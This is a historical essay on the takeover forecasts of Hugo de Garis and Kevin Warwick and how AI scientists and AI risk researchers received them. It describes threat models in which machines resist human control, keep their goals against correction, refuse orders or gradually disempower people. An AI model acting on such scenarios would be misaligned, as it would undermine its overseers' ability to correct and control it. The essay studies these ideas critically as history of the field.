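In 2006 the BBC's science series *Horizon* brought de Garis together with Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who expects people to merge happily with superhuman machines. De Garis was a pessimist, but both men assumed that such machines would arrive this century, so they could only debate whether the machines would be good for people. Malcolm or Colton would have disputed that assumption.

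The two men also disagreed with each other. Warwick called de Garis's scenario a "hellish nightmare" like those in the *Terminator* films, although he had himself written about labour camps run by machines. De Garis once asked Warwick whether he was a Terran or a Cosmist, and Warwick said he was against building artilects. De Garis felt a shiver go up his spine and was reminded of the early debates between Bolsheviks and Mensheviks. He published the story as "First shot in Artilect war fired". Transhumanism Wiki reasonably objects that Warwick was really a Cyborgist, since he wanted a computer in his brain.

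### The scientists' case against the forecasts

Chris Malcolm, a roboticist at Edinburgh, called de Garis's forecasts entertaining science fiction "horror stories" that happened to have caught the media's attention. In *Why robots won't rule the world* (2000), an online collection of arguments against the idea of a robot takeover, he wrote that he was surprised so many well-educated people took it seriously, and so thought it worth explaining why the idea was "silly".

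Whitby argued the point more fully that March in *The supposed inevitability of robot domination* (2000), part of a longer paper on how to avoid a robot takeover. He granted that machines could in principle come to dominate people, but objected that Warwick and de Garis had treated a possibility as inevitable. Like Donaldson in his review of Warwick's book, he argued that intelligence alone does not bring power and that a machine would need a motive to rule. He suspected Warwick of projecting human motives onto the machines. He added that robots would need a great deal of knowledge about the real world, which is hard to acquire. A malicious person might program a robot to dominate people, but Whitby regarded that as the familiar problem of human malice.

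The argument about motives was the strongest of these in 2000, years before Omohundro's work weakened it. The argument about knowledge has held up worst, because language models now learn from a large share of what people have written.

Whitby also distinguished open tyranny from "cultural reliance", in which people grow so comfortable with machines that they more or less willingly give up power. He focused on tyranny, mostly for lack of space, and expected that a way to avoid it would suggest ways to avoid the rest. This focus is unfortunate because the most plausible version of Warwick's argument is much closer to cultural reliance.

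For any of this to happen, Whitby thought, people would have to make a fairly large number of clearly mistaken choices. If a takeover needed ten mistakes, each with an even chance of happening independently, the probability would be

$$0.5^{10} \approx 0.001$$

or about one in a thousand. But the mistakes may well not be independent. If military rivalry pushes a government into the first, the same rivalry will push it towards the next nine. Whitby's reasoning is a good answer to Warwick's claim that a takeover was all but inevitable, and a poor reason to stop worrying about one.

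He worried that sensational forecasts might lead governments to restrict AI research without good reason. So although AI scientists knew more about the subject than the journalists did, they also had something to lose if the public believed Warwick.

### A tracking implant for a child

In August 2002 the murders of two ten-year-old girls in Soham, Cambridgeshire, dominated the British news. Warwick reportedly offered to implant a tracking device in an 11-year-old girl, whose parents hoped it would help the police find her if she was abducted. *Short Cuts* in the London Review of Books called such an abduction "extremely unlikely" and reported that the children's charity Barnardo's had strongly criticised the chip. Many worried parents supported the idea, but it did not go ahead.

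The idea was technically poor. A tag like the one from 1998 was no use for tracking a child. An implant that could report a child's position from anywhere would need a way to find that position, a radio strong enough to reach a phone network, and a battery rechargeable through the skin. At about this time, an American company, VeriChip, was planning to make its own implants trackable, but only in combination with a separate satellite-positioning device. The whole argument for an implant was that an abductor could throw a separate device away.

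Even a working device would have given the child very little protection, because strangers murder only a handful of Britain's more than ten million children each year. She would have had an operation she didn't need, and her parents could have tracked her everywhere. *I, Cyborg*, which catalogues Warwick's media appearances in detail, had come out the same month, so critics naturally suspected another stunt. Perhaps he sincerely wanted to help, but the offer still looked bad, and it had no bearing on whether robots would take over.

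### Eugene Goostman and the Turing test

On 7 June 2014, the sixtieth anniversary of Alan Turing's death, Warwick announced that a computer program had passed the Turing test for the first time. In 1950 Turing proposed testing a machine by whether people could tell it from a human in a typed conversation. He predicted that by about 2000 an average questioner would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. Warwick used this prediction to set the pass mark at fooling 30 percent of questioners.

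Warwick and his colleague Huma Shah ran the contest at the Royal Society in London. Each of 30 judges questioned five chatbots, each in parallel with a person, for a total of 300 five-minute conversations. The winner was Eugene Goostman, a program that three programmers had first developed in St Petersburg in 2001. It played a 13-year-old boy from Odesa, and ten of the 30 judges took it for human.

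Nine would have been exactly 30 percent, so the margin was a single judge. Suppose the program could really fool only a quarter of all possible judges. The chance of its fooling at least ten out of 30 would still be

$$\sum_{k=10}^{30}\binom{30}{k}\,0.25^{k}\,0.75^{30-k} \approx 0.20$$

or one in five. Goostman had already scored 29 percent at a similar contest in 2012, and a program of roughly that standard was likely to cross the line sooner or later.

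Critics also objected that Turing had made a prediction about progress and had not set a pass mark. They said the character gave the program an excuse, because judges forgave a foreign boy for bad grammar and for not knowing things. When the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked the program how many legs a camel has, it guessed a number between two and four. Other programs had already beaten 30 percent. PC Therapist fooled five of ten judges in 1991, and a version of Cleverbot won 59 percent of 1,334 votes at a festival in India in 2011. Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London called the claim "completely misplaced" and said it devalued real AI research.

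Warwick had expected the objection about earlier programs. He said that his contest had included more simultaneous comparisons than any before it, that it was independently verified, and that the judges could talk about anything, as a true Turing test requires. The last point is a fair answer to the comparison with PC Therapist, since the 1991 contest restricted each program to one topic. None of the three answers the objection to Goostman's persona as a boy from Odesa. To their credit, Warwick and Shah later published all of Goostman's conversations so that readers could judge for themselves.

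Warwick's announcement was about a decade early. In 2025 researchers at the University of California, San Diego, reported five-minute tests in which judges compared a person and a language model side by side. The judges took one model, instructed to play a character, for the human 73 percent of the time. Goostman had won with jokes and evasions, and its success did not indicate that such machines were close. As with the radio tag and the Seven Dwarfs, Warwick described a small result as historic.

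### Warwick's standing among engineers

Engineers and doctors thought much better of Warwick than AI researchers did. The Institution of Engineering and Technology gave him its Achievement Medal in 2004 and its Mountbatten Medal in 2008, and the Royal Society of Medicine gave him its Ellison-Cliffe Medal in 2011. By the age of 40 he held higher doctorates from Imperial College and the Czech Academy of Sciences, for research in two unrelated areas. Ten universities have awarded him honorary doctorates.

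Warwick's place on the national research assessment panels is perhaps better evidence than his medals that his colleagues did not think he was a fraud, since people with that reputation are not usually appointed. The panels' academics grade the research of every British department in their subject, and the government uses the grades to distribute money. Warwick sat on the panel for electrical and electronic engineering in 2001, the year The Register was calling him just an entertaining tabloid figure, and he was its deputy chairman in 2008.

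He had earned that trust mostly through work that newspapers never covered. In 1981 the *International Journal of Control* published his method for building self-tuning controllers from a "state-space" model, which describes a machine by its internal variables and how they change. He later published on power systems and industrial machinery. The results of his 2002 implant appeared in *Archives of Neurology*, a peer-reviewed medical journal.

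This record is good evidence that Warwick was a real scientist. It does not make the IQ study or the claims about Goostman any more credible, and it lends little support to his forecasts, because a panel that grades research on electrical engineering has no reason to consider whether robots will rule the world.

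## How AI risk researchers treated the two men, and why

Unlike most of the critics in Britain, AI risk researchers did not think a machine takeover was far-fetched, and de Garis and Warwick had been warning the public about one for years. But hardly any of the researchers built on what either man had written, even though they had heard of de Garis by 1997 and both men's books were on their reading lists by 2012.

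### The Extropians mailing list

Much of the early discussion of AI risk took place on the Extropians mailing list, which started in 1991. Its members hoped that technology would let people live far longer and become far more intelligent. Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Sandberg, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel all posted on it. The public archive begins in 1996, so it does not show whether anyone on the list noticed de Garis's first articles.

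When Finney, a programmer, summarised the *Wired* interview with de Garis for the list in August 1997, he explained the quarrel between Cosmists and Terrans and hardly commented on it. He then described the plan to evolve a brain of a million neurons, adding that de Garis had "a ways to go before his machines take over". He seems to have found it quite normal to expect superhuman machines, but he was amused by how far de Garis's laboratory work was from his forecast.

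Warwick drew less discussion on the list than de Garis did. The main reaction was to Warwick's chapter on the year 2050, which Finney disliked because it made machines the villains.

The most revealing document is a short message that Yudkowsky (2000) wrote in June 2000. Another member had passed on an announcement that the Discovery Channel would show a documentary about the artilect war, and joked that it was all Bill Joy's fault. Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, had argued in *Wired* that April that people should give up some research in robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology. Yudkowsky replied that de Garis had been "doing this long before Bill Joy arrived on the scene". He thought de Garis and Joy treated their portentous statements as a game, and made them because they enjoyed acting concerned in front of television cameras. He saw no sign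 that either man cared about preventing the disasters he foresaw, and thought they had chosen their forecasts and remedies for "dramatic impact" rather than realism.

Yudkowsky sent this message on 22 June 2000. He had been discussing an institute since May, and founded the Singularity Institute on 27 July. By then he knew about de Garis and had already decided that de Garis was not serious.

Yudkowsky gave only his impression of what the two men enjoyed, without evidence. His charge that they did nothing to prevent a disaster is partly unfair to de Garis, who in 1989 had called for a world conference and a new branch of ethics, but it is hard to see how evolving neural networks in Kyoto would have prevented one. His criticism about realism was better founded, because de Garis had no workable plan for avoiding the war. The message was informal and about a hundred words long, and Yudkowsky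 may not have expected anyone to scrutinize it 25 years later.

Yudkowsky's own remedy was to build a superhuman AI that would be friendly to people. According to *Timeline of AI safety*, an online chronology of the field, the Singularity Institute described its purpose until 2006 as creating a "Friendly, self-improving" AI. De Garis would have called that a Cosmist project. To someone with this plan, Joy's proposal to stop the research looked hopeless, and a quarrel over whether to build such machines looked like a distraction from making them friendly.

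### Goertzel's portrait and the 2008 conference

Goertzel was much kinder in his profile *Hugo de Garis*, which he wrote in about 2001 after a colleague asked him whether de Garis was "truly insane or not". Goertzel answered that de Garis certainly was not. He admired the CAM-Brain Machine, although he saw its limits, and thought it made the rest of the AI community look unimaginative. He also praised de Garis for confronting large moral questions while most of his colleagues worked on narrow problems.

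But Goertzel did not believe in the artilect war. If there was another world war, he expected people to fight it over religion, money and national pride. He did think the dilemma was real, and he expected the dispute between supporters and opponents of AI to become a huge part of public debate, mixed up with other human conflicts in a more complicated way than de Garis imagined. His prediction describes the arguments of 2026 better than de Garis's two armies do. De Garis later said that he and Goertzel had essentially the same vision, and differed mainly over whether the artilects would arrive peacefully.

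Goertzel was also an editor of the proceedings of the March 2008 conference in Memphis where Omohundro presented his case that machines would protect their goals. De Garis contributed a paper on the artilect war. Researchers on AI risk have cited Omohundro's paper ever since, and *Timeline of AI safety* gives it an entry, but they have made far less use of de Garis's. Both men wrote for the same conference and a similar audience, so the difference probably has more to do with what they wrote. Omohundro gave an argument that other people could check, attack and extend, while de Garis retold a scenario he had already published as a book.

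### Who was cited

By 2012 AI risk researchers had begun to collect their own literature. *AI risk bibliography draft* appeared that year on LessWrong, a discussion site that grew out of Yudkowsky's blogging. The bibliography generally includes only works that analyze the risk at length. Fifteen of them date from before 2001, including Warwick's *In the Mind of the Machine*. De Garis's *The Artilect War* is among the later works, but neither version of his 1989 essay appears.

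In *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser, who was then running the Singularity Institute, listed the important new ideas about AI risk up to 1993. His thirteen entries include two novels and a play, but nothing by de Garis. Warwick's book came out too late for the list.

Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy treated both men as part of the literature in their 2015 paper *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a machine that can match people across a wide range of tasks. Sotala worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute, and Yampolskiy at the University of Louisville. They listed 18 works whose authors thought AGI might kill at least ten million people or even everyone. The list includes de Garis's *The Artilect War* and Warwick's *In the Mind of the Machine*, along with works by Good, Vinge, Moravec,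 Joy and Yudkowsky.

Sotala and Yampolskiy also responded to the two men's arguments, which few people had done. De Garis argued that merging with a machine was pointless, because the electronic part would be so much larger that the result would hardly differ from an artilect. They replied that this depends on how engineers extend the brain, and that an extension built on the same principles as the brain and joined to it gradually might leave a person's values roughly as they were.

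In their survey "Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk", Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy placed de Garis's Cosmist argument under the heading "Let them kill us", among the reasons for doing nothing about the risk. This was odd, since de Garis had spent years trying to start a debate, but he had invited it by taking the Cosmists' side. They answered that intelligence and value are different things, and cited Bostrom's suggestion that a civilisation of highly intelligent machines might not be conscious, in which case nobody would be there to enjoy it. This is a good reply to a Cosmist who measures worth by processing speed.

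Sotala and Yampolskiy took Warwick's remedy, merging with machines, more seriously. They listed it among the most promising medium-term responses. But they preferred mind uploading, which means copying the information in a brain into a computer, because a partly biological brain would limit how fast a person could think. Warwick doubted that uploading would help much.

The table counts works by each author in these lists. For the two timelines, it counts entries.

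| Author | Muehlhauser, up to 1993 | *AI risk bibliography draft* | Sotala and Yampolskiy | *Timeline of AI safety*, up to 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Vinge | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moravec | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Joy | Too late | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| De Garis | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Warwick | Too late | 1 | 3 | 0 |

On these numbers, the field did not simply ignore the two men. Sotala and Yampolskiy cited more works by Warwick than by Vinge. The clearest gap is in *Timeline of AI safety*, which says it tried to cover scientific speculation from before 2000 as comprehensively as possible. It includes Moravec, Vinge, Kurzweil and Joy, as well as a book by Whitby, who thought the danger overblown, but not the books Whitby was arguing against.

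That gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because the lists are not independent. *Timeline of AI safety* describes a 1977 novel about an intelligent computer worm in nearly the same words as Muehlhauser, so it evidently drew on his list. Later lists were likely to omit whatever he missed in 2012.

### A field that cited almost nobody

Part of the explanation lies with Yudkowsky rather than with de Garis or Warwick. In January 2006 he wrote that as far as he could tell there were "no existing major works to cite" on his subject. By then Good had been writing about it for 47 years, and *The Artilect War* had just come out. Yudkowsky had no formal education after high school and worked largely outside universities, where reviewers make authors read earlier work.

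When Muehlhauser published his timeline, one reader doubted it had been worth his time, since most people in their circle had no strong interest in history for its own sake. Muehlhauser answered that the timeline might at least reduce hero worship. He had also hoped to find a good idea in the old literature that he had not seen elsewhere, but he found none.

So before about 2009, AI risk researchers neglected de Garis and Warwick along with their other predecessors. But when they did start to read earlier work, they gave Good and Moravec more space than de Garis, and that difference needs another explanation.

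### Were the ideas too old?

Muehlhauser included only ideas that were new when they appeared. When a reader suggested the film *The Terminator*, he said it had introduced no important new idea that he could think of. He could have said the same about most of de Garis's essay. Good and Cade had already covered self-improvement and the arms race, and Julius Lukasiewicz had made a point in a 1974 article similar to de Garis's claim that people cannot foresee what a superior intellect will do.

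Even the war de Garis forecast was not entirely new. In Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), a professor persuades his country that machines will supplant humanity. The "machinists" and "anti-machinists" then fight a civil war that is said to have killed half the population. The anti-machinists win and destroy the machines. De Garis forecast a similar war across the whole planet, but thought the pro-machine side had a better chance of winning.

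It is well documented that Muehlhauser followed the rule behind this explanation, but no document shows that he applied it to de Garis. He may never have seen the 1989 essay. The essay would also have passed his test on one point, the puzzle about top-level goals. None of the thirteen entries covers that puzzle, although it later became a serious research problem.

A lack of new ideas does not keep people off the other lists either. Joy's article drew heavily on earlier writers, yet *Timeline of AI safety* names him with Good and Vinge as the commentators who represent the half-century before 2000. Millions of people could read the article in a famous magazine, and Joy had helped found a large computer company. A late restatement can matter historically if enough people notice it. Warwick's book was also widely noticed, at least in Britain, so a lack of new ideas does not explain why a history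 that includes Joy should leave Warwick out.

### Nothing to work on

A better explanation is that nobody built on the two men's work because they left other researchers so little to do. No document proves this, and it is an inference from what researchers did take up.

Good's papers contained problems that people could work on. He wrote in 1970 that people had to keep an eye on the machines' motivation. In 1982 he suggested giving a machine many examples of behaviour people call ethical and letting it work out general theories from them. The proposal was sketchy, but somebody could try it, find where it fails and improve it. Later researchers worked on a similar idea called value learning, which Sotala and Yampolskiy considered one of the two most promising long-term approaches.

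De Garis defined an artilect as beyond human control, which left no point in studying how to control one. The remaining question was whether humanity should build artilects at all, and he expected people to settle it by voting or fighting. His puzzle about top-level goals came close to a research problem, but he treated it as a reason for despair. Omohundro and others later asked a question that has answers, namely under what conditions a machine would keep its goals.

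Warwick did have a research programme, which was to connect people to computers. It required surgery on the nerves of a willing subject, so people who wrote software or philosophy could contribute little. Anyone who expected superhuman machines within a few decades could also doubt that the technology would be ready in time.

Joy and Vinge offered no technical programme either, and they still appear on the lists. The lack of a programme therefore explains a lack of followers better than a lack of citations. This roughly fits de Garis, who got some citations and almost no followers.

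### War between people, or a machine with the wrong goals

De Garis and Yudkowsky also feared different disasters. De Garis feared that people would kill billions of other people before any advanced artilect existed. Yudkowsky worried about a machine that harms people because its makers gave it the wrong goals. This could happen even in a peaceful world where everybody wanted the machine built.

Yudkowsky and de Garis also differed over how fast machine intelligence would rise, and this may matter more. Sotala and Yampolskiy use "hard takeoff" for a rise in a machine's power that gives it effective control of the world within a few years or less. Yudkowsky thought something like this was likely, and argued that people should prepare for it even if it wasn't, because it would leave the least time to correct mistakes. De Garis had ruled out an artilect war if the rise took less than about five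 years, so someone who expected a hard takeoff could accept all his reasoning and still conclude that the war would never happen.

Again, this is inference. Yudkowsky did not mention takeoff speed in his message of June 2000, and found the idea of Cosmists and Terrans absurd. Goertzel's reason for doubting the war concerned human motives, not takeoff speed.

AI risk researchers did become interested in conflict between people, once it took the more familiar form of a race to build AI. In 2009 Carl Shulman and Stuart Armstrong wrote about arms races for the Singularity Institute. The economist James Miller argued in 2012 that a state might launch a nuclear first strike if it believed a rival was about to build an AGI. Such a strike could kill as many people as the artilect war, for a similar reason. But Miller's attackers want the machine for themselves, whereas de Garis's Terrans want nobody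 to have it. States have often fought over who would get some source of power, so Miller's scenario is easier to believe.

Sotala and Yampolskiy cited both Miller and de Garis on arms races. They mentioned the war de Garis forecast alongside a warning from the lawyer George Annas and colleagues that genetic engineering would lead to war between ordinary people and "posthumans". They did not say whether they found either forecast plausible.

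### Machines that fell short

Having laboratories helped de Garis and Warwick with journalists, but it may have hurt them with people who understood the technology, because an expert could compare their forecasts with their machines. Finney did so in a single line. Nobody could make this comparison for Good or Vinge, who had no machines. Vinge taught mathematics and wrote novels, and readers judged his essay on its argument.

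Moravec did build robots, and his early ones took hours to cross a room. Three of the four lists still include more works by him than by Vinge. One difference from Warwick is that Moravec based his forecast on the growth of computing power, and didn't present his robots as proof that the takeover had begun. Warwick pointed to the Seven Dwarfs as evidence, but they weren't enough to support his claim.

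CAM-Brain's failure probably hurt de Garis less with this audience than one might expect. Goertzel admired the machine but still rejected the forecast of war, so a better machine would not have won him over. Yudkowsky didn't mention the machine. Finney's remark is the only one of these early reactions that depends on the hardware, and he wrote it years before the project collapsed.

The explanation for Warwick is only an inference, since no AI risk researcher seems to have put it in writing. Engineers and AI scientists in Britain often said that he oversold small results, most publicly in the dispute over the Christmas Lectures. Some AI risk researchers probably heard about this and kept their distance. They were trying to make a strange subject respectable and had good reason to avoid a man the press called Captain Cyborg.

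### Cameras and contradictions

Yudkowsky's message is direct evidence that love of publicity counted against de Garis. Goertzel recorded de Garis's explanation that he raised the alarm in the world's media because he was helping to create the danger and so felt "a strong moral obligation to stimulate discussion". A person who sincerely wants to warn the public has to appear in public, so his appearances don't prove whether he wanted to warn people or to get attention.

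Yudkowsky made the same charge against both men in the same sentences, yet Joy is on every list that runs late enough to include him, so the charge alone was not enough to ruin a reputation. Other researchers were not bound by Yudkowsky's opinion, and a taste for publicity did not keep people out of the field. The Singularity Institute itself began holding an annual public conference in 2006.

Goertzel also complained that de Garis was building what he warned against. He found de Garis's contradictions "far worse" than those of Joy or the virtual reality pioneer Jaron Lanier, who warned about some technologies while working on others. Yet Goertzel was trying to build a thinking machine too, and so, at first, was the Singularity Institute. The institute differed in claiming that it would make the machine safe. De Garis said that nobody could do that, and carried on with his work. His position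 was harder to defend than theirs, but Goertzel treated it as a fascinating irony rather than a reason to stop reading him.

Moravec's case also suggests that the field didn't judge people by their loyalties. He called intelligent machines our "mind children" and was content for them to take over from us. In 1988 he argued that humanity should build them quickly despite the danger, because a larger and more capable civilisation would be better at surviving asteroids and plagues. Muehlhauser gave that argument an entry. De Garis's Cosmists want much the same thing, but Moravec had found a new reason for it that appeals to people who care about human survival.

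### Outside the circle

The field formed among people who wrote to each other, and for a while Vinge was one of them. Yudkowsky had decided what to do with his life after reading a passage by Vinge as a boy. In 1998 Hanson invited Yudkowsky and 33 others to comment on Vinge's 1993 essay about the intelligence explosion. Thirteen of them replied, Vinge answered, and the discussion moved to the Extropians list.

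The same people heard about de Garis second-hand. Broderick copied out his web page, Finney summarised his interview in a magazine, and Moss passed on the announcement of his documentary. None of the surviving messages are from de Garis himself. Warwick was in much the same position. This supports the idea that distance hurt both men, at least in the early years, because it is easier to mock someone who isn't there to reply.

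It cannot be the main explanation, though. Good was in his eighties when the Singularity Institute opened, and had never belonged to the group. Neither had the legal scholar Richard Posner, who worried in *Catastrophe* (2004) that machines might re-evaluate their goals and refuse to take orders from "a dumber species". According to *Timeline of AI safety*, Yudkowsky's institute discussed Posner's analysis in 2013, and found it interesting partly because he seemed to have reached it independently. De Garis had published a similar worry fifteen years before Posner.

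De Garis's call for a world conference appeared in 1989 in *AI Magazine*, the magazine of the main American association of AI researchers. Two years earlier, the magazine had printed an article by Mitchell Waldrop that introduced the term "machine ethics". *Timeline of AI safety* lists Waldrop's article but not de Garis's call. Waldrop's term caught on, which gave later researchers a reason to look up where it came from, while few people outside de Garis's circle adopted his term "artilect".

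These comparisons can't be conclusive, because they cover only six people who differed from one another in many ways, but they do count against the personal explanations. Joy shared the publicity, Moravec the sympathy for the machines, and Posner the distance. Good, Omohundro and Moravec each had an argument that other people could use, which de Garis mostly lacked.

### Where the neglect was unfair

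The strongest complaint on the two men's behalf is that they were right about several things the field later considered central. Both described an arms race. De Garis saw that a machine able to rewrite itself might not keep its values, and Warwick saw that people would find it hard to switch machines off. Sotala and Yampolskiy credited Warwick with a point about switching machines off that was similar to Good's.

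Sotala and Yampolskiy could have credited Warwick with more. They gave two main arguments for expecting a catastrophe. One was I. J. Good's idea that the machines' abilities would jump suddenly. The other was that people will leave most jobs and decisions to machines until the machines can no longer be replaced, which is the core of Warwick's case in *March of the Machines*. They cited him only as one of several authors on the automation of jobs, and presented the rest of the argument without mentioning him. In 2025 Jan Kulveit and colleagues named this danger "gradual disempowerment", and it became an active research topic. Warwick is partly to blame if readers missed his version, because his descriptions of labour camps and castration obscured it.

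De Garis's political forecast has also held up better than Yudkowsky expected. In June 2000 Yudkowsky listed "Relinquishment? Cosmists versus Terrans?" and asked what planet these people had grown up on. In March 2023 he wrote in *Time* that governments should shut down all large AI training runs and be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He had changed his mind for his own reasons, and he wanted states to enforce an agreement rather than a faction to start a purge. Still, a Terran in one of de Garis's stories could have made the same argument. By then it would have been reasonable to give de Garis some credit for expecting people to reach this conclusion.

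Laughing at de Garis and Warwick, instead of arguing with them about bans and treaties, may also have left the field a little less prepared for governments to take up AI safety. Both men treated AI as a problem for governments and voters at a time when the Singularity Institute mostly supported one man's technical research. As late as 2014, Sotala and Yampolskiy thought regulation of AGI unlikely in the near future, because mainstream academics did not consider it a serious threat, and they ruled out giving up the technology altogether. Nine years later, 28 countries signed a declaration on AI safety at Bletchley Park.

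But there was little in their work to argue with. Warwick called for a treaty against the spread of dangerous machines in 1997, but seems to have left its terms to others. The most detailed proposal that Sotala and Yampolskiy could find was Grant Wilson's, which came seventeen years later. Under his treaty, a body of experts would decide whether there was a "reasonable level of concern" about a line of research. If they found one, states would have to regulate the research and could ban it for a time. The treaty would also provide for ethical oversight of researchers and checks on what they publish. Critics can question terms this specific, which Warwick's call lacked, by asking who would choose the experts or what would happen if a powerful state refused to join.
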